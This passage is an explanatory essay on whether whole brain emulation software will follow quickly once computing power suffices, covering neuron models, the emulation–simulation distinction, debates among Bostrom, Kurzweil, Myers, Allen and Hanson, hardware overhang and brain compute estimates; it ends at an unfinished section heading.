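# Will Brain Emulation Software Follow Quickly Once Computing Power Is Sufficient?

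## What brain emulation is and what the claim says

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), describes scanning the structure of a particular brain in fine detail, then using the scan to build a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has done this for a human or mouse brain. Researchers have built models that span the brains of a roundworm, a larval fish and a fruit fly, but Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, considers none of them fully biologically accurate.

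Running such a model takes a great deal of computing power, which has been getting cheaper for decades. Some forecasters therefore concluded that once computers are fast enough to run a brain, the software will arrive soon after. A related forecast concerns AI that uses the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. Both forecasts depend heavily on what "software" means, and the word covers some very different things that take a little neuroscience to tell apart.

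### Neurons, synapses and the chemistry around them

A neuron is a cell that receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals along a longer fibre called the axon. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane. When the voltage gets high enough, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of one or two milliseconds that travels along the axon. The spikes of any one neuron look much alike, so only their timing and frequency matter.

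An axon usually meets another cell at a synapse, a junction less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. Gerstner and Kistler's *Spiking Neuron Models* states that a single neuron in the vertebrate cortex often connects to more than 10,000 others. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, an adult fruit fly about 140,000, a mouse about 70 million and a human about 86 billion. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses.

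Synapses change with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity. A busy synapse can weaken or strengthen over milliseconds to seconds. Other changes last for hours or days and probably underlie learning and memory. In one common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens when the sending cell fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weakens when the order reverses. Neurons also grow new connections and drop unused ones, so a connectome shows a brain's connections only as they were when it died.

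In neuromodulation, a slower process, chemicals such as dopamine and a large family of small molecules called neuropeptides change how neurons and synapses respond without changing the wiring. The same circuit can then behave differently from one hour to the next. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed recent survey of the field, puts the number of these signals in the hundreds and notes that researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them.

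### Emulation against simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one program can reproduce the low-level workings of a different machine. Sandberg and Bostrom applied it to brains. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail.

They also define the distinction mathematically. The brain has a state x that changes step by step under a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this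 is too demanding, because brains are probably chaotic and even a very good copy would drift away from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer test, that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model learns the text's statistical patterns and can write convincing new pages in the diarist's style, with the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation of that brain would find the actual memory trace, or report that there was none.

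Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which a brain might be emulated, from abstract modules down to quantum mechanics. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons, level 5 adds ion channels and electrical currents, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. When they polled the experts at their 2007 workshop, most guessed that emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6, while two thought that parts of levels 8 or 9 (the states and positions of protein complexes) might be necessary at first. Emulation depends on what they call scale separation, which means that at some level above the atoms, researchers can summarise the finer detail because it makes no difference to the larger behaviour. They concede that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists, and nobody has yet established where it lies.

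For a lower limit there is the "minimal brain emulation". Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of the survey, list its requirements. The model must

- cover approximately all the neurons,
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- represent the diversity of cell types,
- use at least point neurons (described below),
- run at the timescale of spikes.

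The two editions differ slightly on how much of a brain counts as "whole". The full-length edition sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons, and the web edition at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and how well it matches the animal has to be measured separately. The requirements don't include plasticity, neuromodulation or a body, so a model could meet them and never form a memory. Schons sets a much higher standard for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, which includes growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, non-neural cells, neurons with internal structure and a virtual body. A claim that "an emulation" has been achieved could refer to either standard.

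### Two ways to model a neuron

The cheapest spiking model in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the usual form of point neuron. It ignores the cell's shape and keeps track of a single voltage V:

C · dV/dt = (V₀ − V)/R + I(t)

Here V₀ is the resting voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, R is its resistance and I(t) is the incoming current. The leak, (V₀ − V)/R, pulls the voltage back towards rest. When V reaches a fixed threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. Under a steady current, the voltage moves towards V₀ + R·I, so the neuron fires regularly if that value is above the threshold and doesn't fire if it is below. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a standard textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, uses this model as the starting point for more elaborate ones.

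The spike is a rule added to the equation by hand, and the model leaves out the processes in the cell that produce it. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, based on experiments on the squid's giant axon, includes those processes. It tracks separate currents of sodium and potassium ions through channels in the membrane, along with a leak current. Rising voltage opens the sodium channels, which raises the voltage further. Then the sodium channels close, the slower potassium channels open, and the voltage falls. These equations produce a spike without a threshold rule.

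More realistic neuron models require more computation. Zanichelli and colleagues give 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, against a few hundred to well over a thousand for Hodgkin–Huxley. Some modellers also represent the cell's shape by dividing each neuron into compartments, from two to thousands, each with its own voltage and often its own channels. Point neurons leave out features such as bursts of spikes, shifting thresholds and any computation inside the dendrites. Whether an emulation needs these features is part of the unsettled question of what level of detail it must include.

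Synapses need models too. The simplest model is a fixed number, called the weight, that sets how strongly each spike affects the receiving cell. A better one, the Tsodyks–Markram model, gives the synapse a pool of resources that runs down with use and refills over time.

### Five things under one word

People perhaps call every part of a finished emulation software because it would all be stored as files on a disk, but those files would come from very different sources.

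| Part | What it contains | Code or measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator code | Programs that step the equations of many neurons forward in time, such as NEURON, NEST and Brian2 | Code |
| Structural map | The connectome of a particular brain | Measurement |
| Neuron and synapse models | The equations, such as leaky integrate-and-fire or Hodgkin–Huxley | Code once somebody has chosen them; the choice needs experiments |
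| Parameter values | Thresholds, leaks, channel densities and synaptic strengths, cell by cell | Measurement, or estimates fitted to measurements |
| Learning rules, with a body and senses | How synapses change with activity; a virtual body and a world for it to act in | The body and world are mostly code; the learning rules need experiments |

A good programmer with a fast computer can write a simulator, but mapping the connectome of a fly takes laboratory work. Researchers preserve the brain, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Programs then align the images and trace every neuron through them, and people correct the programs' mistakes, which is called proofreading.

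The parameter values are harder to obtain than the map. Electron microscope images show that a synapse exists and how big it is, but they show little about which receptors and ion channels the cells carry. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes the state of a brain in terms of ion concentrations, receptor densities and phosphorylation patterns (chemical tags that switch proteins on and off), none of which is wiring. Researchers can estimate some of these values by recording the activity of living neurons and adjusting the model until it matches. They have to make those recordings while the animal is alive and map the connectome after it dies, so they rarely have both from the same animal.

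In AI terms, the simulator code is roughly the program that runs a neural network, and the structural map and synaptic strengths together are roughly the network's weights. AI developers use computing power to train their weights, but someone who wants to copy an existing brain has to measure them in that brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that progress in these parts had different drivers. Processors, memory and bandwidth improve under Moore's law, the trend of chips doubling in power every couple of years, and a mass market pays for it. The games and virtual reality industries fund simulated worlds. Microscopy and computational neuroscience depend on research money. Some tasks had hardly any sponsor outside brain emulation, including scanning large volumes of tissue and automatically reading cell types, synapses and parameters from the images. They judged these tasks the hardest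 to forecast.

### Three versions of the claim

Testing the claim requires a standard for when an emulation has succeeded, and the field has not agreed on one. Sandberg and Bostrom propose a series of levels, with a parts list and a complete scan of the brain near the bottom. Higher levels require a model that produces brain-like activity such as sleep and waking, then one with the full behaviour and learning capacity of the species, and then one that keeps the memories and skills of the individual. Zanichelli and colleagues favour testing an emulation by its predictions of recorded brain activity, its behaviour in a virtual body, and perturbation experiments, in which researchers switch chosen neurons on or off and compare the effects in the animal and the model. The perturbation experiments matter most for distinguishing emulation from simulation because they test causes directly.

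In the strong version of the claim, computing power is the last obstacle, and everything else follows within years of its arrival. Tested emulations of small animals would support this version if they appeared a few years after computers could run them. It would be strong evidence against it if an animal still had no convincing emulation even though its wiring had been mapped and computers had long been able to run its brain easily. Schons acknowledges that critics already have a possible example in the roundworm, whose wiring diagram dates from 1986.

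Small brains test the claim better than the human brain does. Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain differ by many orders of magnitude, depending on the level of detail, so a defender of the claim can always reply that the hardware has not arrived yet. That reply is weak for a worm or a fly, whose brains fit on a single modern graphics processor if fairly simple neuron models are good enough. A better defence is that slow progress might reflect a shortage of effort as much as the difficulty of the problem, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

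The moderate version claims only that cheap computing speeds up the other parts. This is almost certainly true to some degree, because tracing neurons through images and fitting parameters to recordings are computations, but the size of the effect is an open question. The effect is substantial if the total cost and time of producing a tested model fall steeply as computing gets cheaper. But if the work still has to wait for microscopes, living animals and human proofreaders, faster chips shorten only the stages that were already short.

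Another version of the claim concerns neuroscience-informed AI, which needs no brain scan. Bostrom (1998) argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that it would be enough to learn the brain's basic principles and implement them on a computer, "without necessarily modelling the brain in any biologically realistic way". Of the five parts in the table, this approach mainly requires the learning rules, plus a suitable starting architecture and sensory input. Training would supply the parameter values.

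Highly capable AI would support this version if it appeared soon after the hardware and its decisive ideas came from brain research. A long period of ample computing power with little progress toward such AI would count against it. The evidence would be mixed if capable AI followed cheap computing but owed its success mostly to methods with no basis in biology, such as backpropagation, the standard procedure for training artificial neural networks, which Bostrom himself described as biologically unrealistic. That outcome would support the forecast about timing but weaken the reason given for it. It would also be no evidence for the strong version, because it would not have required mapping or measuring a brain.

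## The arguments that software would follow, and their critics

Bostrom gave a detailed early argument that software would follow hardware, and it was about neuroscience-informed AI. It goes roughly like this:

1. The brain learns by a small number of rules, perhaps two or three, and neuroscientists are close to knowing what they are.
2. The cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does most of the high-level work, starts life fairly uniform and flexible. Builders therefore need little information about its inborn structure.
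3. Cameras, microphones and robot limbs can already supply the experience that a brain-like network would learn from.
4. Instruments for studying the brain are improving fast enough to fill the remaining gaps.
5. So once computers are fast enough, researchers will soon be able to build human-level AI on the brain's principles.

His "wild guess" for step 4 was fifteen years until neuroscientists knew the basic principles, which are much less than a complete account of the brain. He did not claim that anyone could copy a particular person by then. In a 2005 postscript, he described copying a person as an extreme version of the method and linked it to mature molecular nanotechnology.

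### How much of the brain is inborn

Most of Bostrom's evidence concerns how uniform the cortex is. He cites a 1988 experiment in which Sur and colleagues replaced the normal input to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets with fibres carrying visual signals, and the region became sensitive to visual features. Cohen and colleagues found in 1997 that people blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille by touch. Children often recover from damage to the cortex because other areas take over the lost function. The cortex has much the same layers, cell properties and types of connection across regions and species. Human brains also outgrew those of other apes too recently for evolution to have encoded much detailed content in the new tissue.

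Dolphins and whales are a problem for this argument because they have bigger cortices than people but no abstract language. Bostrom answered that the difference might be slight, perhaps an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. He may be right, but even a slight difference can be very hard to find.

Bostrom's premise about learning rules is weaker. The best biological candidate was Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between cells that are active together. He conceded that nobody had explained how it could produce everything a brain learns, such as structured long-term memories, and that it probably had to be combined with reward-based learning and other kinds "yet to be discovered". It is hard to be confident that the list of learning rules is short, or nearly complete, when some of them are unknown. The ferret experiment adds little support, because it shows that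 a patch of cortex can learn from either eyes or ears, but not what procedure it uses to learn.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, used computer science to argue against the idea of a general-purpose cortex. The most general learning methods that a computer can run take time that grows exponentially with the complexity of their environment. Any efficient learner therefore has to "cheat" by having knowledge of its environment built in, and the commenter concluded that the brain must be a large collection of specialised techniques. But the commenter also thought that people learn most of those techniques and inherit only some, which is close to Bostrom's view. The two sides disagree about how much is inherited, and neither had a figure for it.

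The evidence that the cortex is flexible makes emulation look harder. If experience shapes most of the adult brain, someone copying an existing brain has to measure everything that experience put there, whereas an AI builder needs only a small blueprint and can supply fresh experience.

### Moravec's explanation of the slow years

Anyone who expected software to follow hardware had to explain why AI made so little progress in the 1970s and 1980s, while computers kept getting cheaper. Bostrom quotes and adopts the roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation that AI researchers had not been getting faster computers. In the mid-1960s they used machines that cost $10 million. As funding fell, they moved to $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade. Spending per machine fell by a factor of a thousand, about as fast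 as computing per dollar grew, so the typical research machine stayed at around one million instructions per second, which Moravec compared to the brain of an insect.

The shortage of computing power ended as personal computers reached 10 million instructions per second by 1993 and over 100 million by 1997. Moravec observed that machines were suddenly reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country.

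If AI needs far more computing power than researchers had, their failure is poor evidence that they couldn't have written the software. This is a fair answer to people who took the slow decades as proof that AI was impossible. But it doesn't show that software will follow once there is enough computing power, unless hardware was the only thing missing. The successes of the 1990s are some evidence that it was, though by then researchers also had better methods and more data.

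In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, notes that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. Moravec's defenders could answer that little of the growth reached AI laboratories, but only for the years before about 1990. Sandberg did find that hardware had helped in several fields, including chess, computer vision and text processing, but he thought better software had often brought the bigger jumps.

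Moravec's explanation applies poorly to brain emulation. An AI researcher in 1985 could write a promising program and find that it ran too slowly to be useful. But someone who wanted to emulate a mouse brain had no map of it and no parameter values, so they would have had no emulation to run on a faster computer.

### The genome argument

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and well-known forecaster of AI, argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome is small. A press report that users discussed in the forum thread *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010) gives the arithmetic:

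1. The design of the brain is in the genome, which has three billion base pairs. Each carries two bits, making six billion bits or about 800 million bytes.
2. Much of this is repetitive and compresses well. The part that concerns the brain comes to about 25 million bytes.
3. That is equivalent to about a million lines of computer code.
4. So the brain's design is within the reach of engineers.

The biologist PZ Myers called this "awfully bad logic" in a post that Gizmodo published as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its genome. He had cited the genome only to rebut people who thought brain software would take trillions of lines of code. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answers that the genome is only a seed, and that development keeps adding information to it.

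The two agreed more on this point than their tone suggests. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil had already estimated that describing the brain's connections alone would take a million times as much information as the genome contains. He explained the gap by saying that the genome specifies processes that begin with a lot of randomness and then organise themselves as the person interacts with the world. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) gives examples of this interaction: the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to develop properly, the motor system needs to work against gravity, and the language areas need to hear language.

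It helps to write this down. Let B be an adult brain, and let

B = D(G, E, N)

where G is the genome, E is everything the person has experienced, N is chance events during growth, and D is the process by which cells and chemistry turn all of these into a brain. Kurzweil's argument shows that G is small. On his figures, G has about 23 million bytes and the wiring in B about 23 trillion.

That ratio would prove little by itself, because a short program can produce a lot of output. Anyone with the right few lines of code can generate a million digits of pi, for instance. But a brain also depends on chance and experience, which are not encoded in the genome. Two people with identical genomes have different brains, so no one can work out from the genome alone which synapses a particular person has or how strong they are. An emulation needs the values in B, and the size of G puts no limit on the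 work of measuring them.

The genome argument works better for a generic brain, or for AI that borrows the brain's design, but D is still a problem. Running the genome as a program would mean modelling how proteins fold, how cells divide and how axons find their targets. One user in the forum thread joked that the code might be short, but the machine needed to run it would not be so simple. A HuffPost essay made a similar point about genetics, arguing that laboratories had become far faster at reading DNA over two decades but only modestly better at predicting an organism's traits from it, because most traits depend on many genes interacting with each other and with the environment.

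A short program can also be hard to write. There are 2^200,000,000 possible programs of 25 million bytes, a number with about 60 million digits. Nobody would search them blindly, but a program's length is still a poor guide to how long it will take to write. A modern encryption key, for example, fits in 32 bytes, and no existing computer could find one by trying all the possibilities.

Kurzweil's argument does rule out a separate genetic design for each of the brain's circuits. The genome is too small to hold that many designs, so evolution must have reused a limited number of components and growth rules. This supports Bostrom's view that the inborn blueprint is modest.

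### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published an essay against Kurzweil's forecasts. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

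Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and have to keep extending their theories, so each step gets harder. Their prime example was the brain. In a passage reprinted by Kling in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrasted it with a computer's billions of identical transistors and claimed that evolution and environment have individually refined every circuit in the brain. They also said that progress is irregular, and in extracts collected in *Existential risk from AI* they described unpredictable flashes of insight between long stretches of laboratory work, with new paradigms that sometimes force scientists to reopen settled questions.

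Kurzweil answered within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book he was criticising and had ignored its arguments. The genome argument answers part of the essay well, since evolution can't have written individual instructions for every circuit, but it doesn't answer the rest. Allen and Greaves said that environment shapes the circuits too, and Kurzweil agreed.

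They also disagreed about speed. Kurzweil expected knowledge of the brain to grow exponentially, along with the power of scanners and computers. The neuroscientist David Linden objected, according to a post by Cannon (2011), that understanding of the brain grows only linearly, even as data accumulate. Progress in genetics seems to have been closer to what Linden describes. But Allen and Greaves didn't establish their own rate either. AI Impacts points out that their claims are purely qualitative, and that slow progress towards a distant goal doesn't show whether researchers will reach it by a given year. Showing that would take comparable measurements of progress over time, which neither side produced.

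Another reply to Allen, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon 2011), argues that emulation doesn't require understanding at all, because scanning lets people model and simulate systems they don't understand. If so, the complexity brake would slow neuroscience without slowing emulation. Allen and Greaves had already responded to this argument in their essay, saying that a scan shows where the parts are, but somebody still has to know how each part behaves.

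### Models of cells without a theory of the mind

Robin Hanson accepts that requirement and thinks engineers can meet it. He explained why in an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*. He starts with the two ways to move an ordinary program from an old machine to a new one. One is to study what the program does and write a new one that behaves similarly. The other is to write an emulator that makes the new machine act like the old one, then run the original program unchanged. Only the first requires anyone to understand the program.

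To do the same with a brain, Hanson says, people need three technologies:

- cheap computers,
- scans with enough spatial and chemical detail,
- a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals.

People building a brain emulation don't need to know why cells connected in a particular way can recognise a face or form a plan. Engineers have already replaced some organs that exchange signals with the brain, such as ears, without fully understanding either the organ or the brain.

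This is a strong argument that emulation doesn't have to wait for a theory of the mind, but not that it will follow quickly once computers are fast enough. Computing is only one of the three items on Hanson's list, and he expected all three to be ready "within roughly a century". The chemical detail he asks for is also hard to get, since the images used to map a connectome show so little of it.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011) that the comparison with computers is a mistake. An emulator for an old games console works, he says, because people designed the console to a specification, so the programmer knows which details matter and can ignore the rest. Brains have no designer or specification, so modellers have to guess which details they can drop. Lee expected their small errors to grow until the whole model went wrong, as errors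 do in long-range weather forecasts.

Readers of his post pointed out a gap in this argument. One commenter, TJ Parker, noted that not all small errors grow, and that engineers usefully simulate computer chips without capturing every electrical quirk. Another, Dan, took up the weather comparison, noting that a weather model can't predict whether it will rain on a given day next month but can reproduce the climate quite well. Similarly, an emulation has to behave as the person might, but it doesn't need to have the same thought at the same moment.

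Lee's claim that there is "no reason to think it will ever be possible" goes too far. Brains work despite a lot of internal noise, which suggests that much of the fine detail doesn't matter. But he is right that no document lists which details do matter. This affects the schedule because modellers have to justify each simplification by experiment, for every type of cell.

A cellular neurophysiologist with fifteen years' experience of ion channels, commenting on Overcoming Bias, called it absurd to expect a model of the whole brain soon. Neuroscientists did not know how each type of neuron fires in a living animal, and they had not identified all the types of synapse or all the forms of plasticity. Nearly all of their data came from cultured cells and slices of tissue, which are far less active than a working brain. Another commenter thought that Hanson's example of artificial ears proved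 less than he supposed, because the devices rely largely on the patient's brain learning to interpret an imperfect signal. An emulated brain could make up for its own flaws in this way only if the modellers had already got its plasticity right.

### Modelling as search

If nobody knows the right parameters, a computer can try some, score the result, adjust them and try again. Cheaper computing allows more trials. With enough computing power, the argument goes, modelling becomes an automatic search, and the software follows from the hardware.

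Such a search needs a target to score each trial against, and the target differs between AI and emulation. For AI, it can be success at a task, such as winning a game or predicting the next word of a text, which a computer can check millions of times without help. AI developers already train their networks by this kind of search, which is why cheap computing has been so useful to them.

The search target for an emulation has to come from a living brain. A search that rewards only correct behaviour may well find a model that produces it through the wrong internal causes, which would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Finding the right causes also requires recordings from individual neurons in many situations and the results of perturbation experiments. Copying a particular brain requires measurements that contain information about that brain.

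If a million different parameter settings reproduce every recording equally well, a computer a thousand times faster will find more of them sooner, but only another measurement can show which is correct. Jess, a reader of Lee's post, saw a version of this limit in an imagined system that gradually learned to build better biological simulations. Jess thought people would still have to choose what counted as success, and even then the system could grow new brains "in virtual vats" but not copy an existing one.

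Once the recordings exist, more computing power lets researchers fit larger models. It can also help them choose the experiment that would best distinguish between the remaining candidate models, but it does not shorten the experiment itself.

### If the software comes late

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines what would follow if the critics were right and the software arrived decades after the hardware. It starts from an argument, which it attributes to Moravec and others, that hardware to match the brain will become cheap within several decades and that the software will probably follow within two decades of that. Critics usually reject the second step, and Shulman and Sandberg argue that rejecting it has a surprising consequence.

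Sandberg's summary of their talk gives the reasoning. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need nearly the largest computer anyone can afford. Its owners won't be able to run many copies, and its influence will grow only as fast as they can get more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, computers will keep improving while the software is being developed. When the software works, there will be a hardware overhang, meaning much more computing power than the program needs, so its owners can immediately run many copies or run it very fast.

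As a rough illustration, suppose computing per dollar doubles every two years and the software comes L years after the hardware is good enough. The money that would have paid for one copy at the start of the delay will then pay for 2^(L/2) copies, or about a thousand if the delay is twenty years. Sandberg concludes that people who are pessimistic about software should expect AI to arrive late and change things suddenly. He considers a prediction of late but gradual change hard to defend.

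The same applies to emulation, as Sandberg says, if neuroscience turns out to be what delays it. There might even be a second jump. Bostrom suggested that researchers could eventually replace groups of a thousand neurons with substitutes that need much less computing power, though possibly only after studying a working brain model. Later emulations could then run on a fraction of the hardware the first one needed.

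The overhang formula doesn't show that the breakthrough must be close, though people sometimes take the word "overhang" to mean that. The forecaster has to supply the delay L, and the formula gives only the size of the jump at the end. A longer delay makes the eventual jump bigger but no more likely to happen next year.

Sandberg makes a separate argument about how long the wait would last, based on serial bottlenecks. Some work has to happen in order because researchers can't design the next experiment until they have the results of the last one. He suggests that ten thousand people working for one year probably can't match a thousand people working for ten years. If that is true of neuroscience, a larger computer or budget won't shorten the wait proportionally.

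## How much computing is enough, and when it arrived

The delay in the overhang formula starts in the year when hardware becomes good enough, so using the formula requires a figure for how much computing a brain takes. Published figures for the human brain range from 10^13 (10 trillion) to 10^43 operations a second, partly because people have estimated different things. Some figures are for a machine that can use any method to do what a brain does. Others are for an emulation, which has to reproduce the brain's own mechanisms and needs more computing for each one it includes.

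### Doing what the brain does

Bostrom multiplied four round numbers:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits a signal ≈ 10^17 operations a second

The exact product is 2.5 × 10^17, and the calculation treats each bit as one operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. If the exact timing of inputs matters, a model needs time steps of 1 millisecond instead of 10, which raises the figure tenfold. He considered this but kept his original figure because his other inputs were probably too high. Even a tenfold increase would have delayed his forecast by only three to five years, given how fast computers were improving.

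Moravec got a much lower figure from the retina, which picks out edges in an image before sending signals to the brain. Robot vision programs do the same job, so he could see how much computing it takes. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain gave him 10^14 operations a second, or about 1,000 per neuron. Bostrom thought this was reasonable, since he saw no reason for the retina to be more wasteful than the cortex.

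The two figures depend on different software. Moravec's is enough only if programmers can replace groups of a thousand neurons with substitutes that need less computing, and Bostrom conceded that these may come only after a working brain model. Adopting the low estimate therefore gives an earlier date for the hardware but makes the software harder to write.

The most thorough work of this kind is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. He measured computing in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), meaning additions, multiplications and similar steps, and compared four methods:

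- The mechanistic method adds up the operations it takes to model the brain's signalling well enough to match its performance. Bostrom's sum is a simple example. Carlsmith found estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.
- The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, as Moravec did. Carlsmith gave it less weight, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody is sure what all of the visual cortex does.
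- The limit method starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough at body temperature for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. This limits the FLOP/s only if the brain erases at least one bit for every operation that a computer would need, and Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight.
- The communication method reasons from how much information the brain moves between its parts. He mentioned it mainly to encourage others to work on it.

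Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and he gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He warned that the experts he found may lean towards low figures.

His estimates are for running a finished program, which he says "may be very hard to create". If the program has to learn, training it takes additional computing. One of his examples is an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Hardware that can run neuroscience-informed AI may therefore arrive well before hardware that can train it.

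### Reproducing the mechanisms

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for emulation at most of their levels of detail. For each estimate, they multiplied the number of things to track by the operations per update and the updates per second. At level 5, for example, they assumed 10^15 compartments, 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, which gives 10^22 FLOP/s.

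| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and their synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Ion channels and currents, by compartment | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7 | Proteins and gene expression as well | 10^26 | 10^7 |
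| 9 | Positions of protein complexes as well | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

The level 4 figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. The roadmap assumes 10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19. The error matters little compared with the uncertainty about which level is right, since the computing power required rises about a millionfold or more between levels 4 and 6, the range that most of the workshop's experts favoured.

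Simulating a body and a virtual world adds little computation at this scale. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a detailed human body would take around 10^14 FLOP/s and a convincing environment several times that.

### A count for the human brain

The operation counts that Zanichelli and colleagues give for different neuron models allow a more careful estimate. Multiplying the operations per millisecond by 1,000, and then by 86 billion neurons, gives the operations per second needed for the neurons alone. The table uses 300 to 1,500 operations for Hodgkin–Huxley, based on the description "a few hundred to well over a thousand", and its figures rest on the assumption that five compartments need five times as many operations as one.

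| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4–40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 300–1,500 | 3 × 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley | 1,500–7,500 | 10^17 to 6 × 10^17 |

Synapses can change this. The brain has about 4 × 10^14 of them, assuming 5,000 per neuron. Many simulators are time-based, meaning they update every neuron and synapse at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. If each synapse takes three operations per update, the synapses alone need about 10^19 FLOP/s. Replacing the least demanding neuron model in the table with the most demanding one would then raise the total by only about 5%.

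An event-driven simulator updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the average neuron fires once a second, each synapse needs one update a second instead of 10,000, and the computing power needed for all the synapses falls to about 10^15 FLOP/s. The choice of neuron model then matters a lot again. The reduction is smaller in a network that fires more, because the program has to keep track of many events at once.

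This difference probably explains why the two editions of the 2025 survey give different computing requirements for a mouse brain. A figure caption in the full-length edition gives about 10^14 FLOP/s, while the web edition by Zanichelli and colleagues gives 5 × 10^15 to 10^16. Both put the memory at 1 to 2 terabytes, so they seem to describe models of about the same size. The web edition's figures for brain volume and synapse density imply about 2 × 10^11 synapses, or about 3,000 per neuron. Updating each synapse 10,000 times a second, at three operations per update, takes nearly 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is within the web edition's range. The caption's figure works out to only 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, far too little to update 3,000 synapses that often, so it probably assumes event-driven synapses. The same time-based method gives about 10^19 FLOP/s for a human brain, as the web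 edition does.

The full-length survey's model, with five compartments per neuron, is much less detailed than level 5 of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which has 10^15 compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues cite evidence that two to five compartments per neuron are enough in many situations, but say that very detailed models could need hundreds. Their estimates, like the requirements for a minimal brain emulation, leave out neuromodulation, non-neural cells and long-term plasticity.

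They also leave out the computing needed to fit a model to recordings, because it varies too much between projects to give a general figure. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to work out when computing became sufficient, since a modeller may have to run a brain model many thousands of times to find parameters that work.

### When computers reached these figures

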